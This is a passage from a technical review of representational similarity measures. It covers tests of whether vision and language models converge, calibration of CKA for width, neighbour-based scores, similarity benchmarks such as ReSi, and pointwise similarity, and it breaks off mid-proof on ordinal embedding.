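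Comparing a vision model with a language model requires paired data, because the two take different inputs. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with their captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and treated each image and its caption as one data point. For each pair of models, they computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k = 10$ for every pair of layers and kept the highest.

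Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Agreement was higher for CLIP, which is trained to match images with text, and fell when CLIP was further trained to classify images. A separate test compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that did well on many visual tasks agreed closely with one another, while the weak ones differed from the strong ones and from each other.

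Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might converge. Fewer representations suit a model that has to solve more tasks. A larger model is more likely to find the best of these, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised case. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under their assumptions, the best such model has inner products

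$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a, b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and that no two events share either. Two images then occur together exactly as often as their captions do. An ideal image model and an ideal text model therefore have the same inner products up to a constant, and rank the data identically from every anchor.

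Real images and captions do not correspond one to one. Many images fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and no image fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and found that agreement rose with more detailed captions.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy raised three further objections to the derivation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026). Things may occur together at different rates in images and in text. A table of pointwise mutual information for billions of items would have to be very simple to fit into vectors with a few thousand entries, and they know of no evidence that it is. Finally, the result applies to models trained on pairs, and its relevance to ordinary language models is unclear.

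### Correcting for width and depth

The models that predict text better are usually also wider and deeper, and both properties can raise a similarity score artificially. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of two models with a genuine but partial resemblance can approach 1 as their width grows. For Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, the measured value is roughly

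$$\frac{d/n + c}{d/n + 1},$$

where $c$ is the true CKA, $d$ the width and $n$ the number of inputs. With $c = 0.25$ and 1,024 inputs, CKA comes out at 0.37 for 192 units, 0.63 for 1,024 units and 0.92 for 8,192 units. The models in the Platonic comparison cover about this range of widths. Shuffling the inputs gives chance levels of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.89, and rescaling each score so that chance is 0 recovers 0.25 every time.

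Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best, so Gröger and colleagues repeat the search after every shuffle. They applied this calibration to 12 language models and 17 vision models on the same kind of Wikipedia data, and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
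|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (4 vision models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs of models still agreed more than expected by chance on both CKA and shared neighbours. Calibration removed most of the increase in CKA with model capability, but hardly affected the increase in shared neighbours. Video models showed a similar pattern. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which data points are near each other.

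The calibrated CKA results do not rule out a global trend. The 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, and with 12 independent points a correlation of 0.45 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.81. Preprocessing also matters. Huh and colleagues limit extreme activations and scale every vector to length 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the trend in calibrated CKA with language-model size does not change sign under this preprocessing, either at middle depth or in the last layer. It concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

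*Back into Plato's Cave* points out that Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA and instead relied mainly on shared neighbours as evidence for the Platonic hypothesis.

Bangachev and colleagues argue that greater width may also cause a real increase in agreement. A wider model has more room to represent different attributes of its inputs in nearly perpendicular directions, so they interfere less with one another. The directions they extracted from 30 sets of representations became closer to perpendicular as width increased. This is compatible with the calibration study, because shuffling measures only the part of the score that remains when the inputs no longer match.

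#### Do the models agree on distances?

Gröger and colleagues also conclude that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They base this on CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel (bandwidth 0.1), which showed no agreement between most pairs of models after calibration.

This test could hardly have detected agreement. According to *Back into Plato's Cave*, the average cosine between an image and its nearest neighbour among the 1,024 is about 0.80 for DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. For vectors of length 1, a kernel with bandwidth 0.1 gives such a pair a similarity of about two billionths. Every point is then similar only to itself in both models, which would explain why the uncalibrated scores were close to 1. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the same pair has a similarity of about 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues did find agreement above chance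 at that bandwidth. It therefore remains unclear whether models agree on local distances.

### From a thousand images to fifteen million

Among 1,024 images, a photograph of a car may have another car as its nearest neighbour in both models simply because there are few cars. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car, so the two would not match even though both are sensible.

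*Back into Plato's Cave* tests this by keeping the 1,024 images as anchors and adding more candidates. The scores are for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B:

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1% of the candidates | 0.135 | About the same |

Even the score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level, which is less than one in a million. The study argues that this ratio is irrelevant, because models with identical representations would agree no matter how fine the comparison. Most of the remaining single-neighbour matches in the large collections were near-duplicates that the study's filter had missed, such as two crops of one photograph.

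Agreeing on ten neighbours must get harder as the collection grows, so the study also compares models of the same type. With one neighbour, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 as the collection grew to a million items, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP's image model, which were trained differently, agreed less, but their score fell by at most half. The metric alone therefore does not explain the drop in agreement between image and text models.

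However, some of the stable agreement between two vision models or two language models may arise because both process the same pixels or the same words, whereas an image model and a text model do not share inputs. Comparing untrained copies of the models would show how much of the agreement comes from shared inputs.

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the data, so the study interprets the local agreement in Gröger and colleagues' calibration work as agreement about broad categories. The trend with capability supports this reading. Among a million candidates, better language models agreed noticeably more with DINOv2 on the nearest 1%, but no longer did on the ten nearest neighbours.

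#### Several images for one caption

Neighbour scores can also fall when the models and the subject matter of the data stay the same. *Back into Plato's Cave* uses a collection with 12 generated images for each text prompt. As the number of images per prompt rose from 1 to 12, the ten-neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012. With 12 images per prompt, an image's closest neighbours are mostly other images for the same prompt, while the prompt's neighbours are other prompts.

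On the same data, RSA stayed between 0.56 and 0.59, and CKA between 0.63 and 0.66. A low neighbour score on data like these can therefore reflect how many images go with each caption, and the study treats the decline in that score as a limitation of the metric.

### Do newer language models agree more with vision models?

If models are converging, the trend from 2024 should continue. *Back into Plato's Cave* fits a straight line to the 19 language models from the original comparison, predicting agreement with DINOv2 from a benchmark score. It then applies the line to 36 newer models. $R^2$ measures how accurate the predictions for the newer models are. It is 1 if they are perfect, 0 if they are no better than predicting the newer models' average agreement every time, and negative if they are worse.

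| Benchmark | Models | Ten neighbours | Calibrated RSA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Original | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | Newer | 0.30 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Wikitext (text prediction) | Original | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Wikitext | Newer | 0.49 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Original | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | Newer | −1.75 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

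The neighbour trend partly continues on the first two benchmarks but fails on GSM8K and three other tests of knowledge and reasoning. On these four tests, newer models score higher than the old ones but do not agree more with DINOv2. Additional training in following instructions or in reasoning does not explain this, because newer models without such training also depart from the trend.

A language model can improve at mathematics without learning more about what images show, so GSM8K may be a poor test of convergence between images and text. The neighbour trend was already weak on GSM8K among the original models. The plateau in RSA on HellaSwag and Wikitext is stronger evidence against continued convergence, because RSA had previously risen clearly with both scores.

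In the figures for the original models, Spearman RSA's trend with capability survives calibration much better than CKA's, even though RSA is also a global measure that ranks all pairs of inputs. Gröger and colleagues' before-and-after comparison does not include RSA. The contrast they found between neighbours and CKA may therefore be due as much to ranking similarities instead of using their sizes as to looking at nearby points.

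#### Better captions

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, from November 2026, instead finds that agreement between newer models continues to rise with capability as long as the captions are clean and informative. Models trained separately on images and text can agree more than models trained to match images with text, but they still agree much less than two models of the same type.

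The captions could explain part of the conflict. *Back into Plato's Cave* tested newer models with the original Wikipedia captions, many of which describe little of the image. It also found that longer, generated captions raised calibrated RSA on the 1,024 images from 0.48 to 0.64 and calibrated CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. Gröger and colleagues also used the original captions, which limits the agreement they could have found. But even with detailed captions, the ten-neighbour score still fell as the collection grew to a million.

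Language models also differ in how consistently they represent different captions of one scene. A model that is more sensitive to wording will score lower against a vision model, even if it captures the scene just as well. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) corrects for this on two data sets, which changes both the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with scale. If the uncorrected score rises with model size, larger models could be capturing more of the scene, or they could be less sensitive to wording.

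### What do image and text models agree on?

*Back into Plato's Cave* uses ImageNet, whose photographs have class labels, to look for the source of the remaining disagreement. It compares DINOv2 with 12 language models given generated descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement stopped improving once the descriptions reached about 100 to 250 words. By then, CKA between images and text had reached 83–92% of its level between two vision models, but RSA had reached only 51–58%.

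The two measures differ because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the data vary most. When the study kept only the three largest principal components of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA between the models was 0.75. With all components, RSA fell to 0.55, while CKA fell by only 0.01. Those three components carry 80% of the weight in CKA, although they contain less than a third of each model's variance.

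Comparisons between models of the same type suggest that the smaller components are not simply noise. Adding them lowered RSA by only 0.02 between two vision models and by 0.003 between two language models, so models of the same type share much of this detail. The study's other evidence is less convincing. Each model's reduced representation grows more like its full one as components are added, but this would happen even if those components were pure noise, because adding them brings the reduced version closer to the full one.

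The study's percentages do not neatly fit its conclusion that images and text agree on the coarse layout and differ in the fine order within classes. When the study averages each class into one point, RSA between images and text is 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. When it ranks images only within their own class, the percentage is about the same, at 77–85%.

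The low 51–58% result comes from ranking all pairs of individual images. With 1,000 classes of equal size, about 99.9% of those pairs contain images from different classes. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from how details of single images, such as pose or background, affect their distances to images from other classes.

### Why would rankings agree?

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require identical representations. They assume that every item has a few attributes from a long list. The Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, is a tourist attraction and part of a transport network. A model gives each attribute a direction and represents an item as a weighted sum of its attributes' directions, plus noise:

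$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X) \odot M(X)\big) + \eta.$$

Here $Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the item has, and it is the same for every model. The weights $M$, the directions $A$ and the noise $\eta$ differ between models. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each attribute by its own weight.

The similarity of two items then has three parts: signal from the attributes they share, bias from directions that are not quite perpendicular, and noise. Suppose all attributes have equal weight, and bias and noise together change a similarity by at most 0.1. Then items that share at least 40% of their attributes always have a similarity of 0.3 or more, and items that share less than 20% never do. Any two models that meet these conditions must agree on which items are clearly related.

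The models need not agree on the order of close candidates. An item that shares 60% of the anchor's attributes can have a similarity as low as 0.5, while one that shares 50% can reach 0.6. In a collection of millions, many candidates are this close together. The theory is therefore consistent with both the agreement among 1,024 images and the sharp fall in agreement in larger collections, although it was presented as an explanation of shared neighbourhoods.

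They test each part of the account on 24 models, which give 30 representations because the image–text models have two each:

- **Signal:** They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. The resulting features usually shared more neighbours across models than the original vectors did, especially between images and text. Most exceptions were between models of the same type.
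- **Bias:** Subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the vectors to length 1 increased agreement for every pair of models.
- **Noise:** Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones. Agreement fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency. Errors in a statistical estimate shrink in the same way as the number of observations grows. The pattern remained when the tests used only words of one grammatical type or only words that every model reads as a single unit.

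The results fit the account but do not establish that the extracted features are the attributes in the theory. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters, and single words are much simpler than the sentences and images in the main debate.

#### Languages with a shared hierarchy

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive agreement from the structure of the data. They build artificial languages in which each sentence starts as a single symbol. Each symbol expands into two others, so after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. Two languages share the rules for the early rounds, which stand for meaning, but have different rules for the later rounds, which stand for vocabulary and grammar.

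The best way to predict the next token in such a language is to infer the hidden symbols from the bottom up and then work back down to the token. If a network does this layer by layer, its early and late layers represent features specific to one language, while its middle layers represent the symbols that both languages share. A sentence and its translation should therefore have the most similar neighbours in the middle layers.

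Doshi and colleagues trained small transformers on these languages and measured agreement with information imbalance, which they prefer because the mutual nearest-neighbour score depends on sample size. Agreement peaked in the middle layers, as predicted, and was higher when the languages shared more rules and when the networks had more training data. Agreement also appeared between two networks that had each learned only one of the languages, so it does not require a shared network or shared training sentences.

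The theory also makes a new prediction. A middle layer still carries language-specific information from earlier layers because later layers need it, so removing everything that a linear formula can predict from the previous layer should make the shared meaning more prominent. Doshi and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, with English sentences and their Romanian or Polish translations. Agreement improved in most layers of both models.

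A network could have similar rankings for the two languages while storing them in different directions. Doshi and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier to read a hidden symbol from one language and then applying it to the other. The classifier transferred only if the network's training data included enough sentences that mixed the languages. With no mixed sentences, more data made the neighbours more similar, but the classifier still did not transfer.

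The shared hierarchy is an assumption, and the tests on real models involve only languages. Doshi and colleagues suggest that images and captions could also be two surface forms of one hierarchy. If so, models should agree on the abstract levels and differ on details found only in images or only in text. This is close to the result of the large comparison of images and text.

### Models of molecules and materials

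Scientific models offer another test, because their inputs can describe exactly the same object. One model may take a molecule as input in the form of a string of characters, while another takes the positions of its atoms. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Its main measure is a version of CKA that counts only points that are neighbours in both models.

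String-based and atom-based models of small molecules agreed more than the best pairs of image and language models had on the same measure. The molecules were close to their most stable shapes, so the strings contained most of the information in the atomic positions. For proteins, agreement between sequence models and structure models was nearly twice as high as the best for small molecules. These results suggest that models of different types can agree more when their inputs contain nearly the same information.

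Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately also agreed more with the best-performing model. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it may seem, because a model trained on similar data to the best one is likely both to perform well and to resemble it. Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data influenced the representations more than architecture did. For example, one model trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the atom-based models trained on materials, including one with almost the same design.

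On small molecules, the local measure correlated strongly with distance correlation, a global measure that compares all distances. But the two measures gave opposite results when Edamadaka and colleagues compared familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. Most of the atom-based models had trained on materials, and they agreed more about close neighbours on materials than on unfamiliar molecules. By distance correlation and information imbalance, they agreed more on the unfamiliar molecules.

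Edamadaka and colleagues interpret the global agreement on unfamiliar molecules as a shared failure. Nearly all the models seem to represent these molecules with little information, and the model whose errors they examined also predicted the molecules' energies less accurately. If several models keep only a few obvious properties of a molecule, they can rank the data in much the same way because they all miss the same differences.

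## Do the measures detect similarities and differences that are already known?

The measures often give conflicting results, for example on whether image and text models are converging. We have no independent way to know how similar two networks are, so researchers test the measures indirectly. They either train models so that some pairs should be more alike than others, or check whether models with less similar representations also make less similar predictions. No measure has done best on all of these tests.

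### Early tests of sensitivity and specificity

In 2021, Ding and colleagues proposed judging measures as one judges a statistical test. A measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and it should ignore changes that don't. In their first trials, described earlier, CKA missed the deletion of most of a representation's components, and projection-weighted CCA reacted too strongly to a different random start. These trials relied on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues went on to measure abilities directly:

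1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as the layer or the random start.
2. Measure an ability for each one, such as the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on it.
3. Take the most accurate representation as the reference.
4. For each of the others, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
5. Report the rank correlation between the distances and the differences.

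The Spearman correlations for the language model BERT were:

| How the representations differ | Ability | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random start | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted components and random start | Classifying film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of the final training stage | Resisting misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
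| Random start of both training stages | Handling antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random start of both training stages | Handling numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The first two rows are fairly easy tests, because accuracy differs greatly between layers and between representations with many components missing. The third row compares 100 models with the same initial training. Its test uses sentence pairs such as "the judge saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the judge", which contain the same words although the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed from ordinary sentences partly predicted which models would fail on these unusual ones.

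Projection-weighted CCA did best in that row. Its sensitivity to the random start had counted as a fault in the first trials, but here some of that sensitivity reflected real differences in behaviour.

Ding and colleagues recommended Procrustes distance for its consistency. On the language tests, it averaged 0.58, only slightly above CKA (0.56) and projection-weighted CCA (0.54). They did not test any neighbour-based or rank-based measures.

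### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is much broader. It covers 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven data sets of text, images and graphs. (A graph here is a set of linked items, such as papers that cite one another.) There are six tests:

| Test | Models or layers | What a good measure should show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ten copies of a network with different random starts | Less similar pairs differ more in accuracy |
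| Outputs | The same ten copies | Less similar pairs differ more in their predictions for individual inputs |
| Random labels | Groups trained with different shares of random labels | Models in the same group are more similar |
| Shortcuts | Groups trained with an artificial clue to the label, which is correct more or less often | Models in the same group are more similar |
| Augmentation | Groups trained with different amounts of altered data | Models in the same group are more similar |
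| Layers | The layers of one network | Nearby layers are more similar than distant ones |

*ReSi* ranks the measures on every combination of test, data set and architecture. These are the places of seven measures out of 24, ordered by median rank:

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$-NN Jaccard similarity | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Rank similarity | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| Second-order cosine | 1 | 11 | 5 |
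| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The first three measures depend only on neighbours. Second-order cosine compares an anchor's similarities to the points near it in either model between the two models. Neighbour-based measures did well on graphs and images but ranked in the middle on language, where CKA came first.

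*ReSi* concludes that there is "no free lunch" and that the choice of measure should depend on the task. Distance correlation, which compares two centred tables of distances much as CKA compares kernels, still came second or third in every domain. It would be a reasonable default for someone with no particular test in mind, though most measures' ranks varied widely from test to test.

#### One model in detail

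The results for BERT on film reviews show how the strengths differ. The first two rows and the last are Spearman correlations, with the sign set so that higher is better. The others are areas under a precision–recall curve, which reach 1 if every pair from the same group scores above every pair from different groups:

| Test | Jaccard | Rank similarity | RSA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
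| Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Outputs | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Random labels | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Shortcuts | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Augmentation | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The neighbour-based measures were better at detecting shortcuts and differences in output, while CKA and RSA were better at detecting random labels and augmentation. On the image network ResNet-18, all five measures detected shortcuts almost perfectly, but RSA ordered the layers much better than Jaccard (0.97 against 0.55).

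The chance level for the group tests is roughly the share of model pairs that come from the same group. With five models per group, that share is 0.44 for two groups and 0.17 for five, so a value of 0.35 is worse than guessing with two groups but clearly better with five.

The accuracy test is noisy because ten models give only 45 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level. But the pairs share models, so the real threshold is higher, and none of the five correlations in the first row reaches it.

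#### Different architectures, different winners

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reports the same tests for more architectures. On the accuracy test, RSA scored 0.24 for VGG11, an 11-layer image network, and −0.35 for VGG19, a deeper version. CKA scored −0.06 for BERT but 0.48 for SmolLM2, a larger language model. A good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that a measure will work on another.

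Khandait and Gerken also propose measures that combine several layers. These measures turn each layer's similarities into a random walk that tends to step between similar inputs, then chain the steps from successive layers, so two inputs end up close only if the layers jointly connect them. One of these measures, AD-CKA, scored 0.43 on the accuracy test for BERT, higher than any of the 24 original measures. Another, AD-DistCorr, scored 0.74 on the output test for SmolLM2, compared with 0.57 for ordinary distance correlation. On the antonym test from 2021, AD-CKA scored 0.41, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes.

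The comparison is not quite even, because the new measures use several layers while the others use only the last one. Layers spread across the network worked best in the accuracy test, and the deepest layers worked best in the output test, so someone with a new pair of models would not know in advance which to choose. Results on graphs were mixed.

#### Whole rankings from each anchor

*ReSi* tests 24 measures but does not include TSI or a within-anchor rank correlation, so it does not show how well scores based on an anchor's whole ranking would do. The evidence for TSI comes mostly from the constructed cases described earlier, where it behaved as intended.

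Soares and colleagues also treat their CLIP experiment as a case with a known answer, in which agreement between images and text should rise with model size. TSI, QSI and the neighbour scores all rose, but CKA fell between the medium and the large model. They link the fall to the increase in width from 512 to 768 units. But greater width usually raises CKA between unrelated representations, so this bias would not explain a fall. With only three models, it is also hard to rule out that the large model's arrangements of images and labels really are less alike in the respects CKA emphasises.

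### Does the score track behaviour?

The models in *ReSi*'s prediction tests differ only in their random start. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models that differ much more, including convolutional networks, transformers and untrained networks. For each of 20 data sets, they trained a linear classifier on every model's representations. They then compared the classifiers in several ways, such as whether they were wrong about the same images. Finally, they correlated the behavioural similarity of each pair of models with its representational similarity:

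| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA (with Kendall's tau) | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The study also included the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which was not among the three measures that stood out.

The untrained networks may account for much of this ranking. The study uses $d'$ to measure how well a score separates two kinds of model. $d'$ is the gap between the average score within a kind and the average score between kinds, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Procrustes separated trained from untrained models with a $d'$ of 3.73, while the values for CCA and regression were only 0.57 and 0.55. The behavioural comparisons also separated them clearly. If four of the 19 models are untrained, 60 of the 171 pairs contain one trained and one untrained model, and a measure could reach a high correlation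 mainly by giving those pairs low scores.

Later results fit this explanation. In *ReSi*, where all the models are trained and differ only in their random initialisation, the correlation between Procrustes similarity and output similarity was 0.63 for one graph network, 0.40 for BERT and 0.24 for ResNet-18. For BERT, both Jaccard and rank similarity did better than Procrustes. Bo and colleagues say that their comparison covers coarse differences and that finer ones, such as different initialisations, remain to be studied.

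#### Separating families of models

Another test is whether a measure groups models by design. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, applied it to 35 trained vision models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. RSA with Spearman's rho separated the families best:

| Measure | $d'$ | Chance that a pair from one family scores above a pair from two families |
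|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 93% |
| Soft matching (pairs up individual units) | 3.59 | 90% |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 90% |
| Linear regression | 2.02 | 81% |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this test relies on a human intuition that models in the same family should be alike. Bo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that intuition, since none of their behavioural comparisons separated architectures well (the best $d'$ was 0.61). A measure that separates families strongly may be detecting differences in how the models were built, which could have little effect on how they behave. Whether that is an advantage depends on what the user wants to know.

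Combining measures can separate groups even more sharply. *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models* (2025) merges several similarity matrices into one and separates brain regions with a $d'$ of 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single measure. Part of the gain may come from the merging method, similarity network fusion, which strengthens links between items that share neighbours. This tightens existing clusters, and a smaller spread within groups raises $d'$ even if the merged matrix contains no new information.

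### Scores for individual inputs

A single score for two models can hide disagreement about a few inputs. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, give every input its own score, called pointwise normalised kernel alignment (PNKA). They centre both models' representations, take the inner products of input $i$ with all the inputs in each model, and compute the cosine between the two lists:

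$$\mathrm{PNKA}(i) = \cos(K_i, L_i),$$

where $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the $i$-th rows of the two kernel matrices.

In one study, researchers trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Such networks usually have a CKA above 0.9 in the layer before the output. Most of the 10,000 test images also had high pointwise scores, but about 710 scored below 0.85. The two networks disagreed most often about the classes of these low-scoring images, most of which were misclassified. Some of the link between disagreement and misclassification is automatic, because when two networks predict different classes, at least one must be wrong.

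Kolling and colleagues then altered 10% of the test images, and the altered images scored lower than the rest. They designed one kind of alteration to fool one of the two networks, so disagreement was to be expected on those images.

Pointwise scores can also show how a change affected a model. Kolling and colleagues examined methods for removing gender stereotypes from word vectors. A successful method should mainly change the vectors of words in stereotyped pairs, such as "doctor" and "nurse", and leave alone those of words that are gendered by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress". But in all three modified sets of vectors, the words gendered by definition changed most. Two of the methods mainly strengthened the gender information in those words, which improved the methods' results on the usual test without removing much of the stereotype.

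#### Does low agreement predict different behaviour?

The link between pointwise scores and predictions does not always hold. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compares how similarly two models represent ImageNet images on which their predictions agree and images on which they differ. By the global measures, the models represented the images with different predictions more similarly. Only Jaccard similarity was lower for these images, and only slightly.

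How much models disagree about an input is partly predictable. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, measured how many of an image's 50 nearest neighbours one vision model shares, on average, with three others. They then trained a small network to predict this number from the first model's representation alone. They did this with each of six models as the first model. On new images, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement was 0.70 to 0.77, so the predictions explained about half of the variation.

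This means a single model's vector contains information about whether other models would place the image differently. That information may be simple. Some classes may be harder than others, and in a crowded region many points are almost equally close, so small differences between models change which 50 are nearest.

#### The same analysis with ranks

A within-anchor score is already a score for one input, and PNKA is very close to the within-anchor Spearman coefficient. Because the representations are centred, the inner products in each row add up to zero:

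$$\sum_j x_i \cdot x_j = x_i \cdot \sum_j x_j = 0.$$

The cosine between two lists that each have a mean of zero is their Pearson correlation. PNKA is therefore the Pearson correlation between the anchor's inner products in the two models. If we replace the inner products with their ranks and leave out the anchor itself, we get the within-anchor rho.

Because distant points dominate it, a score based on the whole ranking can miss exactly the inputs that matter here. Suppose two classifiers sort images into ten classes of equal size. For one anchor, model A puts all the cats first and all the dogs second, and model B puts all the dogs first and all the cats second. The order is otherwise identical:

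| Score for this anchor | Value |
|---|---|
| Within-anchor rho | 0.99 |
| Share of the ten nearest neighbours in common | 0 |
| PNKA, if the nearest class is much closer than the other nine | about −0.1 |

The two models would probably assign this image to different classes, yet rho is close to 1 because 80% of the images keep the same rank and the rest move by only a tenth of the list. A neighbour score is better for finding such images. But with $k = 10$ the score can take only 11 values for each anchor, so a larger $k$ or an average over several pairs of models gives a more reliable list of them.

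### What the tests take for granted

Tests based on predictions rest on the assumption that different predictions come from different representations. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich found an exception in ImageNet models trained to resist small deliberate changes to an image. The more resistant these models were, the more similar their representations were according to several measures, but the less their predictions on ordinary images agreed. Retraining only the final classifiers made the predictions more alike, so much of the disagreement had come from those classifiers. A measure that correctly gave these models high similarity scores would therefore do badly on a prediction test.

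Bo and colleagues read out behaviour with linear classifiers that draw on all the units at once. They point out that a readout using only a few units could favour different measures, because it would depend on what individual units encode.

Tests based on design assume that the training had its intended effect. *ReSi* checks that each group of models behaved as planned, but acknowledges that two models with identical behaviour may still work differently inside. A low score for two models from the same group could therefore be correct, even though the test counts it as an error.

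Measures also differ in what they ignore, so the kind of change a test uses can affect which one does best. *ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the representations are first scaled to the same overall size. The unscaled version ranked higher on graphs (fifth against tenth) and language (fourth against seventh), but the scaled version ranked higher on images (sixth against eleventh). Scaling removes useful information if overall size reflects something the models have learned, but removes noise if size is an accident of training.

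*ReSi* also compares only models that take the same type of input, uses the last layer in all but one test, and does not vary settings such as the number of neighbours. Its results therefore give little evidence about which measure is best for comparing an image model with a language model, the comparison at the centre of the convergence debate. When one of the six tests resembles the intended use, its results are a better guide than the overall ranking. For example, to find models of the same design that make different predictions, *ReSi* recommends Jaccard similarity for images, distance correlation for text and RSA for graphs.

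## Does agreement in similarity rankings show that two models share internal structure?

Even a measure that passes every test in the previous section shows only how similarly two models arrange their inputs. Researchers often want to conclude more from a high score, such as that the models work in the same way, but whether they can depends on what they mean by shared structure. Two models share a geometry if their vectors form the same shape, apart from rotation, reflection, shift and overall scale. They share information if anything we can read out of one model's vectors, such as whether a photograph shows an animal, we can also read out of the other's. They share a computation if they get from input to output by the same steps.

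If two models share a geometry, they also share information, at least the information a linear readout can extract, because the readout can compensate for a rotation or a change of scale. Models can share information without sharing a geometry, since stretching one axis of a model's space keeps all the information but changes the geometry. Neither shared geometry nor shared information implies that the models perform the same computation, as the earlier lookup table example shows.

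### When rankings fix the geometry

Researchers had conjectured since the 1960s that the order of the distances between points in a large set nearly determines the points' positions. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014) proved this in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*. If the distances between all pairs have the same order in two arrangements of enough points, one arrangement is approximately a rotated, reflected, shifted and rescaled copy of the other. Their theorem uses the pooled ranking, but Arias-Castro (2015) showed in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* that within-anchor rankings are enough, so the result also covers two models with a TSI of 1.

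The proof works in the limit, where the points fill a region and model B's arrangement is a continuous function of model A's. In the plane it goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose $y$ and $z$ are equally far from $x$ in A. If we move $z$ slightly outwards, $y$ is closer to $x$ than $z$ is, so B cannot place $y$ further from $x$ than $z$. Letting the move shrink to nothing, and then swapping $y$ and $z$, shows that the two are also equally far from $x$ in B.
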